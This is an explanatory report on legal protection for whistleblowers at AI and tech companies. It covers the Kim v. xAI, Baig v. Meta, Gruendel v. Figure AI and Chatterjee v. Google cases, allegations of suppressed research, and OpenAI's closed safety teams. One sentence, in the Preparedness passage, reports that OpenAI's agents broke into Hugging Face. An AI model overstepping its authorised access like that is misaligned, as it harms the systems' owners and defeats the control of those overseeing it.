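The state legislature added this rule in 2003, after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, but some courts kept using an older test. Kruger (2022) resolved the disagreement in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court. Wallen Lawson stocked PPG's paint in Lowe's home improvement stores. He said his supervisor had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer wanted, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would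 not have to buy it back. Lawson made two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he refused to take part. PPG investigated and eventually stopped the practice, but it left the same supervisor in charge of evaluating him. Lawson was also missing his sales targets. Some months later, the supervisor and the supervisor's boss recommended dismissing him, and PPG did so.

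A federal judge used the *McDonnell Douglas* test, named after a 1973 discrimination case, and threw out Lawson's claim because he had too little evidence that poor performance was a pretext. Under that test, once the employer gives a legitimate reason, the employee has to prove that the reason is a pretext for retaliation. This approach is based on the assumption that an employer has one true reason. Kruger held that the test does not apply to section 1102.5 cases, because an employee can win even when the employer's reason was genuine, provided that retaliation was also one of its reasons. The same rule applies at summary judgment, when a judge decides whether a claim has enough evidence to go to trial. The employee must still prove an intent to retaliate. Kruger's ruling covered only the method of proof, not why PPG had dismissed Lawson.

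The ruling helps most when the critic did break a rule, because an employer can lose even if it would probably have dismissed the employee regardless. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a researcher's memo about an illegal practice contributed to her dismissal, and a 60 per cent chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway for mishandling a file. She wins, because she needs only more than 50 per cent, while the company needs clear and convincing proof. Justia's *CACI No. 4604. Affirmative Defense*, a standard instruction for California juries, equates that with "highly probable".

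An employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees, plus a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. The penalty is small compared with the equity an AI researcher may lose, so the damages matter far more. California also presumes retaliation when an employer acts against someone within 90 days of certain complaints. But *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill that created this presumption, ties it to section 98.6 and the state's equal pay law. Section 1102.5 has no such presumption of its own. Under that section, a dismissal the week after a safety report is evidence for the employee, but it does not require the employer to disprove retaliation.

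### The federal route for securities violations

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, violations of SEC rules, or violations of federal law on defrauding shareholders. The employee may report to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. A claim starts with a complaint to OSHA. If the Labor Department has made no final decision after 180 days, the employee can take the claim to a federal court.

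The burdens of proof under Sarbanes-Oxley are nearly identical to California's, as Kruger noted. Federal law is now easier on the employee in one respect, because the US Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that a Sarbanes-Oxley claimant does not have to prove retaliatory intent. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 adds a separate claim with double back pay, but only for people who reported to the SEC before the employer retaliated.

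Unlike the SEC's Rule 21F-17 on contracts, the Sarbanes-Oxley protection applies mainly to companies with publicly traded securities and to their contractors, so it offered little to employees of a private company such as xAI in 2025. At a listed company, a safety researcher would have to connect the danger to investors. Reporting that the company does not test for a danger would not be enough on its own, but it might be if the company had told shareholders that it does.

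### Devin Kim v. xAI and SpaceX

Devin Kim joined xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in 2024. He was one of the first members of its post-training team, which refines a model after its initial training, and he later led work on research tools. He sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in Santa Clara County Superior Court on 9 June 2026, according to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a summary by the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw.

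Kim says he repeatedly warned xAI's leaders that Grok lacked adequate safeguards against discrimination, misinformation and help with weapons. He says Elon Musk expected the company to test for safety properly, but Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who supervised Kim, defied those instructions and rejected Kim's proposed safeguards. Ba then abruptly dismissed him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he accuses both companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. He also says the dismissal cost him equity, and he is seeking punitive damages.

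xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment, and press reports of the suit contain no reason from either company for the dismissal. Nor is there any reported ruling. Everything publicly known about the dispute therefore comes from Kim.

The hardest part of Kim's case may be showing that he reported illegal conduct. The law firm's summary describes section 1102.5 as protecting reports of threats to public health or safety, but the section's text mentions only violations of law. In his complaint, quoted by Claims Journal, Kim argues that xAI's neglect of safety made it all but certain that the company would break the law, for example by encouraging discrimination or helping such weapons to spread. xAI could reply that this is a prediction, and that the section protects information about a violation. A test result showing that Grok already treated people in a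 way the law forbids would support his claim much better than a general warning. California's SB 53, which protects some reports about catastrophic risk, took effect about three months too late to cover him.

The planned presentation helps Kim more than timing usually helps a dismissed employee, because the section covers an employer who acts on the belief that someone may disclose a violation. But Kim says he had already complained many times, and if the leaders had heard those complaints, stopping the presentation would have achieved little. It would have achieved much more if Ba had been keeping the warnings from his superiors, and the complaint's contrast between Musk's wishes and Ba's conduct suggests that he was. Emails showing who arranged the presentation and when Ba decided to dismiss Kim could settle the matter.

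Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) noted that Kim's suit came months after a worldwide uproar over people using Grok to digitally undress others in images. The uproar makes a complaint about weak safeguards easier to believe, but it isn't evidence of why Ba dismissed Kim. The timing of the suit doesn't make his claim false, although he filed it three days before SpaceX's planned stock market flotation, when the company had most reason to avoid bad publicity, and a week after the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced him as its president.

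### Attaullah Baig v. Meta

Attaullah Baig's case is about data security at WhatsApp and is included only because WhatsApp's owner, Meta, also builds AI models. It has publicly progressed further than Kim's case, and it shows how a detailed complaint can fail without any finding that its facts are wrong.

Baig joined WhatsApp in 2021 and says he soon found serious security failures. By his account, 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data, and attackers were taking over about 100,000 accounts a day. He thought this broke securities law and a 2020 Federal Trade Commission order, under which the company had paid a $5 billion penalty and promised stronger privacy protection.

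Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) sets out the dates in the executive's complaint. In January 2024 he wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its general counsel, alleging among other things that the central security team had falsified reports. He filed a report with the SEC in November and told Zuckerberg about it in a second letter in December. Meta dismissed him in February 2025, about a month after he told the company that he had also complained to OSHA of retaliation. He sued in federal court on 8 September.

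Meta says it dismissed Baig for poor performance. Carl Woog, a WhatsApp spokesman, called the suit "a familiar playbook" in which a dismissed employee goes public with distorted claims. Another spokesman disputed that Baig had been head of security, saying he was a software engineering manager with several directors above him. Baig's lawyer responded with emails in which Meta employees called Baig head of security. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a person's formal grade often differs from what colleagues call them.

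Meta says the Labor Department dismissed Baig's OSHA complaint, while his lawsuit says that 180 days passed without a final decision. Both statements can be true, because OSHA's initial findings do not become final if the employee objects and asks for a hearing.

On 23 March 2026 a federal magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, dismissed the suit but allowed Baig to amend it. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) reports that he had not alleged enough facts to show he had reported a breach of the SEC's rules on disclosing cybersecurity problems, or the elements of securities or wire fraud. Beeler also found that his reports did not relate to internal accounting controls, according to Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*. The ruling depended on the narrow scope of Sarbanes-Oxley. Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower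 suit dismissed* (2026) says the suit concerned possible violations of the FTC order. That is a privacy order, so it protects users rather than shareholders. California's section 1102.5 would probably have suited such a report better, because it covers violations of any statute or rule.

Baig has since filed a fourth version of his complaint. Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* reports that Meta has asked the court to dismiss it permanently, arguing that the complaint repeats theories the court has already rejected and still does not show that the managers responsible knew about his reports. The second argument is serious, because a middle manager who gave Baig a bad review may never have heard about his letter to the chief executive. Baig responds that his bosses had threatened him over his reporting for years. If he can name the managers and the dates, Meta's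 argument becomes much weaker.

### Robert Gruendel v. Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, a California company that builds humanoid robots, sued the company in federal court in November 2025. CNBC reported that he had warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also said a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure dismissed him in September 2025, days after what he calls his most direct and best documented safety complaints.

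Gruendel's suit also alleges that Figure showed two prospective investors a safety plan he had prepared, then gutted the plan after they invested. He warned that this could look fraudulent. The allegation gives him a way to meet the illegality requirement even if no law sets a safe strength for a robot's arm.

Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that it would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says the company cited a change in business direction when it dismissed him. If he can prove that, the changed explanation counts against Figure, because a company that had documented poor work would not ordinarily need to mention its business direction. Employers do sometimes give a kinder reason than the real one, but in that case his earlier performance reviews should contain the criticism. Gruendel's claim may be a weaker test of legal protection for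 AI whistleblowers than its subject suggests, because a robot that injures someone in a workshop is easier to bring within existing safety law than a chatbot that might help someone build a weapon.

### Satrajit Chatterjee v. Google

Satrajit Chatterjee, a researcher at Google, clashed with the company over whether a scientific result was correct. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, could arrange the components of a computer chip in under six hours, producing layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers. Chatterjee led a team that tested the claim against other methods and wrote a rebuttal.

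The New York Times reported that Google declined to publish the rebuttal and dismissed Chatterjee shortly afterwards, in March 2022. The company said that it had vetted the *Nature* paper thoroughly and stood by it, that the rebuttal did not meet its standards, and that it had dismissed Chatterjee for cause. Wired reported complaints from colleagues that he had tried for years to discredit the two women who led the chip project. Google and Chatterjee agree that the company blocked the rebuttal and then dismissed him, but they disagree about whether it dismissed him for criticising the paper or for his conduct towards colleagues.

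Chatterjee had to allege more than inaccuracy, because publishing a mistaken paper is not a crime. His suit, filed in the California county court where Kim later sued, alleged that Google had relied on overstated results in talks with a prospective cloud-computing customer, which he considered fraud. In 2023 a judge let his whistleblower claim go forward. No court is known to have decided why Google dismissed him.

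Outside scientists have not settled the technical question in a way that would decide the lawsuit either. *Nature* warned readers in 2023 that others had questioned the paper's performance claims, then published an addendum in 2024 but did not retract it. Whether or not Chatterjee was right about the chips, he could have had reasonable cause to suspect fraud, and he could have lost his job for the way he treated people.

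### What each stage of a lawsuit establishes

| Case | What the employee reported | To whom | Gap before dismissal | Employer's stated reason | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim v. xAI and SpaceX | Weak safeguards in Grok | Supervisors and company leaders | Repeated complaints; dismissed just before a planned presentation | None reported | Complaint filed, June 2026 |
| Baig v. Meta | Security failures at WhatsApp | Zuckerberg, general counsel, SEC, OSHA | About 13 months after the first letter to Zuckerberg; under two months after the second | Poor performance | Dismissed in March 2026 with leave to refile; Meta seeks permanent dismissal of the fourth version |
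| Gruendel v. Figure AI | Robots able to cause serious injury; a gutted safety plan | Chief executive and chief engineer | Days, by his account | Poor performance; earlier, he says, a change in business direction | Complaint filed, November 2025 |
| Chatterjee v. Google | Overstated results in a chip-design paper | Managers and internal reviewers | Shortly after Google refused to publish his rebuttal | Dismissal for cause | Claim allowed to go forward, 2023 |

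A complaint establishes only what the employee alleges. It is more useful than an anonymous press quotation because a named person commits to dates and events that the employer can check, and courts can penalise lawyers who file baseless claims. But the employee's side decides what to leave out, and the employer's first public reply is often a sentence from a spokesperson.

When an employer asks a court to dismiss a case at the outset, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would break the law. The court that let Chatterjee's claim continue therefore decided only that his allegations, if true, could amount to illegal retaliation. Likewise, Beeler's ruling against Baig did not find that WhatsApp was secure or that Baig had performed badly. A refusal to dismiss matters mainly because it leads to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents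 and answer questions under oath. If a manager wrote an email complaining about a critic and proposing a bad review, it is likely to surface during discovery.

A settlement proves very little about the facts. The parties usually admit no fault and often agree not to discuss the terms. A company might pay a large sum because the documents were damaging, or because it was about to sell shares and wanted to end the case.

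A verdict is the strongest of these results, but readers can still infer too much from it. A California jury that finds for the employee has decided that retaliation contributed to the dismissal and that the employer failed to prove it would have dismissed the employee anyway. It has not decided that the employee's safety warning was correct, because the employee needed only reasonable cause to believe it. A verdict for the employer is more ambiguous. The jury may have rejected the retaliation claim, or it may have found that the company retaliated but would have dismissed the employee anyway for another reason. The company could truthfully announce that it had won in either case, and only the jury's answers to the separate questions would show which it was.

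### Claims that go to private arbitration

Many employees' claims are never heard in open court because the employees have agreed to arbitrate disputes. Courts can overturn an arbitrator's decision only on narrow grounds. Companies prefer arbitration partly because it is quicker and cheaper, which can also benefit employees who could not afford years of litigation. California passed a law in 2019 to stop employers from making arbitration a condition of employment, but a federal appeals court held in 2023 that federal law overrode it.

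Outsiders sometimes learn of an arbitration by accident. When xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets, OpenAI (2025) replied in a court filing that a senior finance employee had left xAI because he refused to take part in unlawful activity there, as he had alleged in a recent arbitration demand. The filing is poor evidence that xAI broke the law, because it summarizes only one side's claim and OpenAI stood to gain in the lawsuit by making xAI look bad. But it is good evidence that such claims exist in arbitration, where the public cannot read them.

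Companies can also use arbitration to restrict what a critic says. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, published a memoir about the company in 2025, and Meta obtained a preliminary arbitration decision that barred her from promoting it or disparaging Meta. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports that she asked a federal judge to throw out the decision, and that Meta argued she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout.

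Congress has barred employers from enforcing advance agreements to arbitrate Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claims, so someone in Baig's position can sue in court whatever they signed on joining. A 2022 law does the same for disputes involving sexual harassment. SpaceX dismissed eight engineers after they complained about Musk's sexually charged social media posts. They relied on the 2022 law, and on 10 November 2026 a federal appeals court refused to send their case to arbitration, according to Brittain (2026), in *SpaceX must face sex-bias claims after appeals court rejects arbitration request*. Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration* reports that the engineers did not have to "adequately allege" harassment to stay in court. The judges split two to one, as Holland (2026) noted in *Sexual harassment claims can trump SpaceX’s arbitration clauses*.

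Neither exception covers a warning that an AI model is unsafe. If Kim signed an arbitration agreement with xAI, the defendants could ask the judge in Santa Clara to enforce it. Kim could then rely on the engineers' victory over the same parent company only if his dispute also involved sexual harassment.

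## Research held back and safety teams closed

Chatterjee could sue Google because it had dismissed him. Researchers usually have no grounds to sue when a company only blocks their papers, so courts rarely see the drafts. Most public evidence of withheld research comes from leaked documents, researchers who have resigned and, in Meta's case, lawsuits over harm to young users.

### How publication review works

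Researchers at large AI companies generally need their employer's permission to publish. Procedures differ, but the stages are usually similar. The researcher proposes a project and, on some subjects, has to consult lawyers or public relations staff before starting. Before the conference or journal deadline, the researcher sends a draft to internal reviewers, who look for trade secrets, legal problems and mistakes, and ask for changes. A manager then approves, delays or refuses the paper. If it is approved, the researcher submits it to the conference or journal, which sends it to independent scientists for review.

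A company may limit what its researchers publish to protect secrets and users' data. It also has a legal reason, because in many countries it can lose the right to patent an invention if it publishes before filing. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and helped write several versions of its publishing rules, resigned in October 2024 partly because of such limits. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he still called some of them reasonable.

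Suppression is easier to prove when it happens late in a research project. If reviewers rewrite a conclusion, someone can compare the two versions, and if a manager blocks a finished paper, the draft still exists. But a researcher who hears that a topic would be unwelcome may never begin the study, which may leave no document. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent changes of wording relative to abandoned projects.

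Even with two drafts to compare, it can be hard to tell whether a requested change improved a paper or softened it. Google, for example, said that "Stochastic Parrots" was missing references, and adding them could have made the paper more complete or softened its criticism.

### Altered papers at Google and delays at DeepMind

In 2020 Google added an extra round of review for papers on "sensitive topics". According to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), a reprinted Reuters investigation, Google told researchers on internal web pages to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on these topics. They included face analysis, bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China, Israel, Covid-19, self-driving vehicles, and categorising people by race, gender or politics. On one page, Google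 explained that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

The reporters learned that Google had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper was about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The authors then removed every reference to Google's products.

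A draft of that paper included concerns that recommendation systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and too little diversity of content. The published version instead said they could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. This changed much more than the tone, since it would give readers nearly the opposite impression of all three issues.

The other changes were smaller. A source told Reuters that a paper on understanding foreign languages had softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate at reviewers' request. The published text mentioned using Google Translate in one place and the need to "review and fix inaccurate translations" in another, so a careful reader could still work out that the product made errors.

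A third paper found that AI systems could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After a review involving more than 100 emails, the researchers removed a passage on how this might break copyright and European privacy law, and Google published the rest. A company lawyer has good reason to cut such a passage, since anyone suing Google would quote it and the scientists were not experts in copyright. But without it, readers had to work out for themselves why the result mattered.

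Google declined to comment on the investigation. Earlier that month, Dean had said that the company was improving its review process because too many checks "can become cumbersome". He also said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. The three altered papers that reporters heard about would be a small fraction of that, but there may have been others. Four Google researchers, including Mitchell, who still worked there at the time, told Reuters they believed the company was starting to interfere with important studies of harm.

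By 2025 the complaints at Google DeepMind, by then Google's main AI laboratory, were more about commercial secrecy. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that the Financial Times interviewed seven current and former DeepMind scientists about stricter vetting. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that the new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. DeepMind told the Financial Times that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that the changes would preserve its teams' ability to publish.

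An embargo on training methods keeps useful ideas from competitors, but it doesn't conceal a danger unless the method itself creates one. A more serious claim is that DeepMind held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others. But researchers also said that it held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Publishing a competitor's flaws would have helped Google, so protecting its own image can't be the whole explanation. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel with OpenAI over the flaws in each other's products.

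### Publishing at OpenAI

Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk, but it did not address his claim. He did not name any paper that the company had stopped or changed, so his claim is hard to check.

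Brundage's complaint was milder. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications "from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He also wanted to be less biased and to be seen as independent, and he could not say which reason mattered most. He recommended OpenAI as a place to work and said safety research inside the company was valuable, though some commentators treated his post as an accusation of censorship. While still an employee, he also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for artificial general intelligence, a statement that a company determined to silence him would presumably have tried to stop.

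Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, resigned in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing rigorous research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises a Wired investigation. Anonymous sources told Wired that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish work on economic harms such as job losses and preferred favourable results. One such result was a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day. At least one other member of the economic research team had left.

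Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in a message to staff that OpenAI should still talk about hard subjects. But he wrote that it was not only a research institution, because it also put AI into the world and people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes". A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, and that the team's analysis covered disruption as well as benefits.

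Kwon's argument has some force. A company that announces its product will eliminate a type of job will immediately have to say what it plans to do about it. But if researchers must wait until the company has an answer, the worst findings will take the longest to appear, because they are the hardest to answer. Growth in the research programme doesn't show that unwelcome findings are being published either, since a larger team could publish more papers and still leave those out.

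Cunningham is credible in one respect, because he went through OpenAI's review himself when he co-wrote research there on how people use ChatGPT. He now works at METR, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. The public still does not know which economic findings, if any, OpenAI refused to release. A list of the team's finished drafts, with the date and result of each review, would show whether papers about job losses took longer to review or failed review more often than papers about time saved.

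### Meta's research on virtual reality

The most detailed accounts of withheld research come from Meta. They show how a company can shape a study from the first question to the final report. However, they concern virtual reality headsets and social networks, and do not show how Meta reviews its AI research.

In September 2025 six current and former Meta researchers told Congress that the company had suppressed evidence of danger to children in virtual reality. Two of them testified in the Senate. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) says that Meta assigned a lawyer to each researcher working on sensitive subjects, and that the lawyer had to approve plans, data and reports "at all stages of work". It also says that the company limited research topics, questions and methods, softened or deleted findings in reports, and sometimes had recordings and notes destroyed.

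Sattizahn also described a survey he ran in which 44 per cent of headset users reported some harm in the previous three weeks. The survey defined harm broadly, and the most common complaint was rudeness, at 39 per cent, but 14 per cent reported physical sexual advances. Women were more likely than men to say the harm had caused anxiety or stress (47 per cent compared with 23 per cent). He said Meta told him to present the results as a problem for the whole industry, then removed the questions about emotional harm from later studies because it considered the answers too "risky" to know.

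In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), Savage said that in 2022 she became the first researcher Meta had assigned to children's safety in virtual reality, eight years after it bought the headset maker Oculus. A lawyer told her what she could and could not study. She could not tell senators what share of children had met bullying, sexual demands or pornography in virtual reality, because Meta had not allowed her to find out. She also thought she could not have published her reports from early 2022 if she had written them a year later.

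Savage suggested a legal motive. A federal privacy law restricts what companies may do with data about children under 13, and she said Meta would have had to remove those users if it acknowledged they were there. AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) describes internal documents in which an employee estimated in 2017 that 80 to 90 per cent of people in some virtual rooms were underage. The documents also include advice to researchers to "be mindful" of how they framed studies and to avoid words such as "illegal".

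Meta denied the allegations. Its spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said they consisted of "a few examples stitched together" to fit a false narrative, and that the company had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in its virtual reality division since early 2022, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Meta introduced company-wide rules for research on social issues in 2023. TechRepublic's *Did Meta Cover Up Child Safety Risks in VR?* reports that Meta said the rules were meant to ensure accuracy and to bring findings into other company decisions. Lever also said Meta had no blanket ban on research about children under 13. Sattizahn (2025) replied in written answers to senators that the six had never alleged one. They alleged that Meta revised the research misleadingly and deleted data.

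The figure of 180 studies therefore doesn't refute the accusation, because Meta could have approved all of them and still removed the most important questions from some. It would be more useful to know how many proposals it refused and what the lawyers changed in the ones they approved. Sattizahn's claim about emotional harm is fairly easy to check, because the questionnaires from before and after the change should still exist, along with the messages explaining the change.

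His most serious allegation is that his team learned in Germany that adults had demanded sex acts and nude photographs from underage users, and that Meta ordered him to erase the evidence. Meta said that privacy rules require it to delete information it has collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. That would be a good reason to destroy a recording in which a child could be recognised, but not to omit the demands from a report that named no one.

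Both witnesses said that the controls tightened after 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Meta product manager, leaked internal research on teenagers' mental health. In August 2026, a senior data analyst at Meta told a Tennessee jury that the company should not release user research, because the leak had shown him that people would misinterpret and misrepresent it (Law360, *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). Leaks may thus inform the public about existing studies but discourage a company from carrying out more, and AI companies could react in the same way.

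### The halted study of Facebook

Meta also stopped a study, code-named Project Mercury, of whether Facebook made people unhappy. Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to a November 2025 court filing described in a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2025). Lawyers for American school districts suing Meta and other social media companies had obtained documents about the study through discovery.

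The filing alleges that Meta then cancelled further work, did not publish the result, and told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. One staff researcher wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that staying quiet would look like tobacco companies "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves".

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company had stopped the project because its method was flawed. LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025) quotes his fuller explanation that the study showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they gave it up. This is a real difficulty because participants always know whether they have given up Facebook, whereas a drug trial can use a placebo to hide who has had the medicine. Stone said Meta had designed a pilot to see if it could overcome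 the problem, and ended the project when it could not.

According to the filing, Meta's staff said at the time that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings, so Meta did not invent this reason in response to the lawsuit. The phrase, which the plaintiffs treat as an excuse, describes the same flaw, because people who have read that Facebook is harmful will expect to feel better without it. Meta had good grounds for stopping if the pilot's plan required from the start that the project end unless the researchers removed this effect.

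Meta had weaker grounds for not publishing. Stone said that public "deactivation studies" had found the same effect, so outside researchers evidently thought such results worth releasing despite the flaw. Meta could have published the pilot and explained why it distrusted the result. Its answer to Congress may have been defensible on a narrow reading, because the study lasted only a week and cannot show what years on Facebook do to a teenager. But members of Congress would surely have wanted to hear about the study so they could judge that for themselves.

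The public has seen these documents mostly through extracts that the plaintiffs' lawyers selected, and Meta called them cherry-picked. In August 2026, a week into a jury trial in California, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle related claims by 47 states that it had designed addictive features and hidden the harm (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The settlement does not establish why Meta ended Project Mercury.

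### The closure of OpenAI's safety teams

A company can also reduce inconvenient research by breaking up the team that does it. OpenAI has closed four teams with a safety role since 2024.

OpenAI announced its superalignment team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to learn how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and pledged 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his group had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month that managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests for processors, and that the team had never received close to the promised 20 per cent.

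The pledge was vaguer than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, spread over four years, not a fifth of what the company would own later. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 total would be 10 per cent of the total by mid-2024 and 2.5 per cent by mid-2026. OpenAI could also have planned to provide most of it towards the end. But the company closed the team after ten months, and it had refused the team's requests when the team was far below its allowance, which is hard to reconcile with any reading of the promise. Because OpenAI had named a team and published a figure, outsiders had an unusual chance to check a company's commitment to safety research, and the evidence suggests that OpenAI broke it.

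The AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when Brundage left. It had advised executives and the board on whether OpenAI, and the world, could manage increasingly powerful AI. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August of that year, and that staff had only nine days to test a version of GPT-4o before its launch. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher, resigned soon after the team closed. She thanked OpenAI for supporting unusual policy research, but wrote that she no longer saw a place for herself to continue it there.

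Brundage arranged for some of the team's projects to go to a new group called Mission Alignment, under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI disbanded that group as well, in February 2026. It had six or seven members, according to Platformer, and worked on explaining the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation, and Achiam became the company's "chief futurist".

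In August 2026 OpenAI closed Preparedness, the team it had set up in 2023 to measure whether its models could help people carry out catastrophic acts, such as building biological weapons or launching large cyberattacks. This closure may matter more than the previous two because OpenAI relied on these measurements to decide what safeguards a model needed before release. It came a month after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, though the timing does not show that one led to the other.

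OpenAI usually defends closing a safety team by saying it will integrate the work more deeply across its research, as it did when it dissolved the superalignment team. This is a sensible argument. A separate safety team may write excellent papers that the people building the product never read, whereas a safety researcher who sits with the engineers can change a model while they are still training it. OpenAI also went on hiring safety researchers, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, after it had closed the first two teams.

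Whether integration works depends on what happens to the people and projects afterwards. OpenAI could publish the number of staff and the share of computing power it devoted to safety before and after each closure. Outsiders could check whether the transferred researchers stayed and whether their projects led to papers or product changes. It also matters who can delay a release. If the person who judges a model's dangers now reports to the person responsible for launching it on time, integration has weakened the safety work even if nobody lost a job.

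The few publicly known results are mostly discouraging. John Schulman, the co-founder who took over the alignment work in May 2024, left for Anthropic three months later. Some of AGI Readiness's projects went to a team that lasted less than a year and a half. AGI Readiness's economic researchers went to work under the new chief economist, and about a year later Cunningham complained that economic research was turning into advocacy. OpenAI can reply that it expanded that research after the move. Even so, the case shows how a reorganisation can change what researchers publish without anyone ordering them to be silent, because their new manager wants different things from them.

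### What companies and universities publish

If companies routinely suppressed unwelcome research, their published work might differ from that of universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares the two, using 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. The researchers credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, which reduced the totals to 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers. They used an AI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from the full collection.

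Strauss and his colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for terms related to risks that appear once a product is in use, such as misinformation, persuasion, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and errors in medicine or finance. About 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers matched. The researchers concluded that companies neglect these risks, and blamed commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall than universities did (16 per cent against 12 per cent), but concentrated on testing models and making them behave as intended before release.

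The gap between 4 and 6 per cent comes mostly from two subjects. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation and 53 on medicine, while companies published eight and nine. The other six categories add up to 3.5 per cent for companies and 3.2 per cent for universities, although a paper that matched two categories counts twice. Companies published 24 papers on hallucinations and similar errors and universities published 28, so companies published about twice as many in proportion to their output. These errors embarrass companies too, so a general policy of hiding embarrassing subjects would not produce this pattern.

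Much of the difference in medicine may exist simply because universities have medical schools and hospitals, and AI companies usually have neither. Researchers also choose employers that do the work they enjoy, so someone who wants to study disinformation may never apply to OpenAI. Strauss and colleagues found no paper from companies or universities on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Company lawyers can't have caused the lack of university papers, but the companies' refusal to share data on how people use their products may have contributed to it.

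The method also misses some of what companies disclose. The researchers excluded system cards, the documents in which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic describe a new model's risks and test results, and did not collect papers from Meta's website. A keyword search will also miss papers that discuss persuasion in other words. But a paper counts in full even if reviewers removed its most damaging conclusion, so the recommendation paper that Google's reviewers changed would look the same in such a dataset as an unaltered one.

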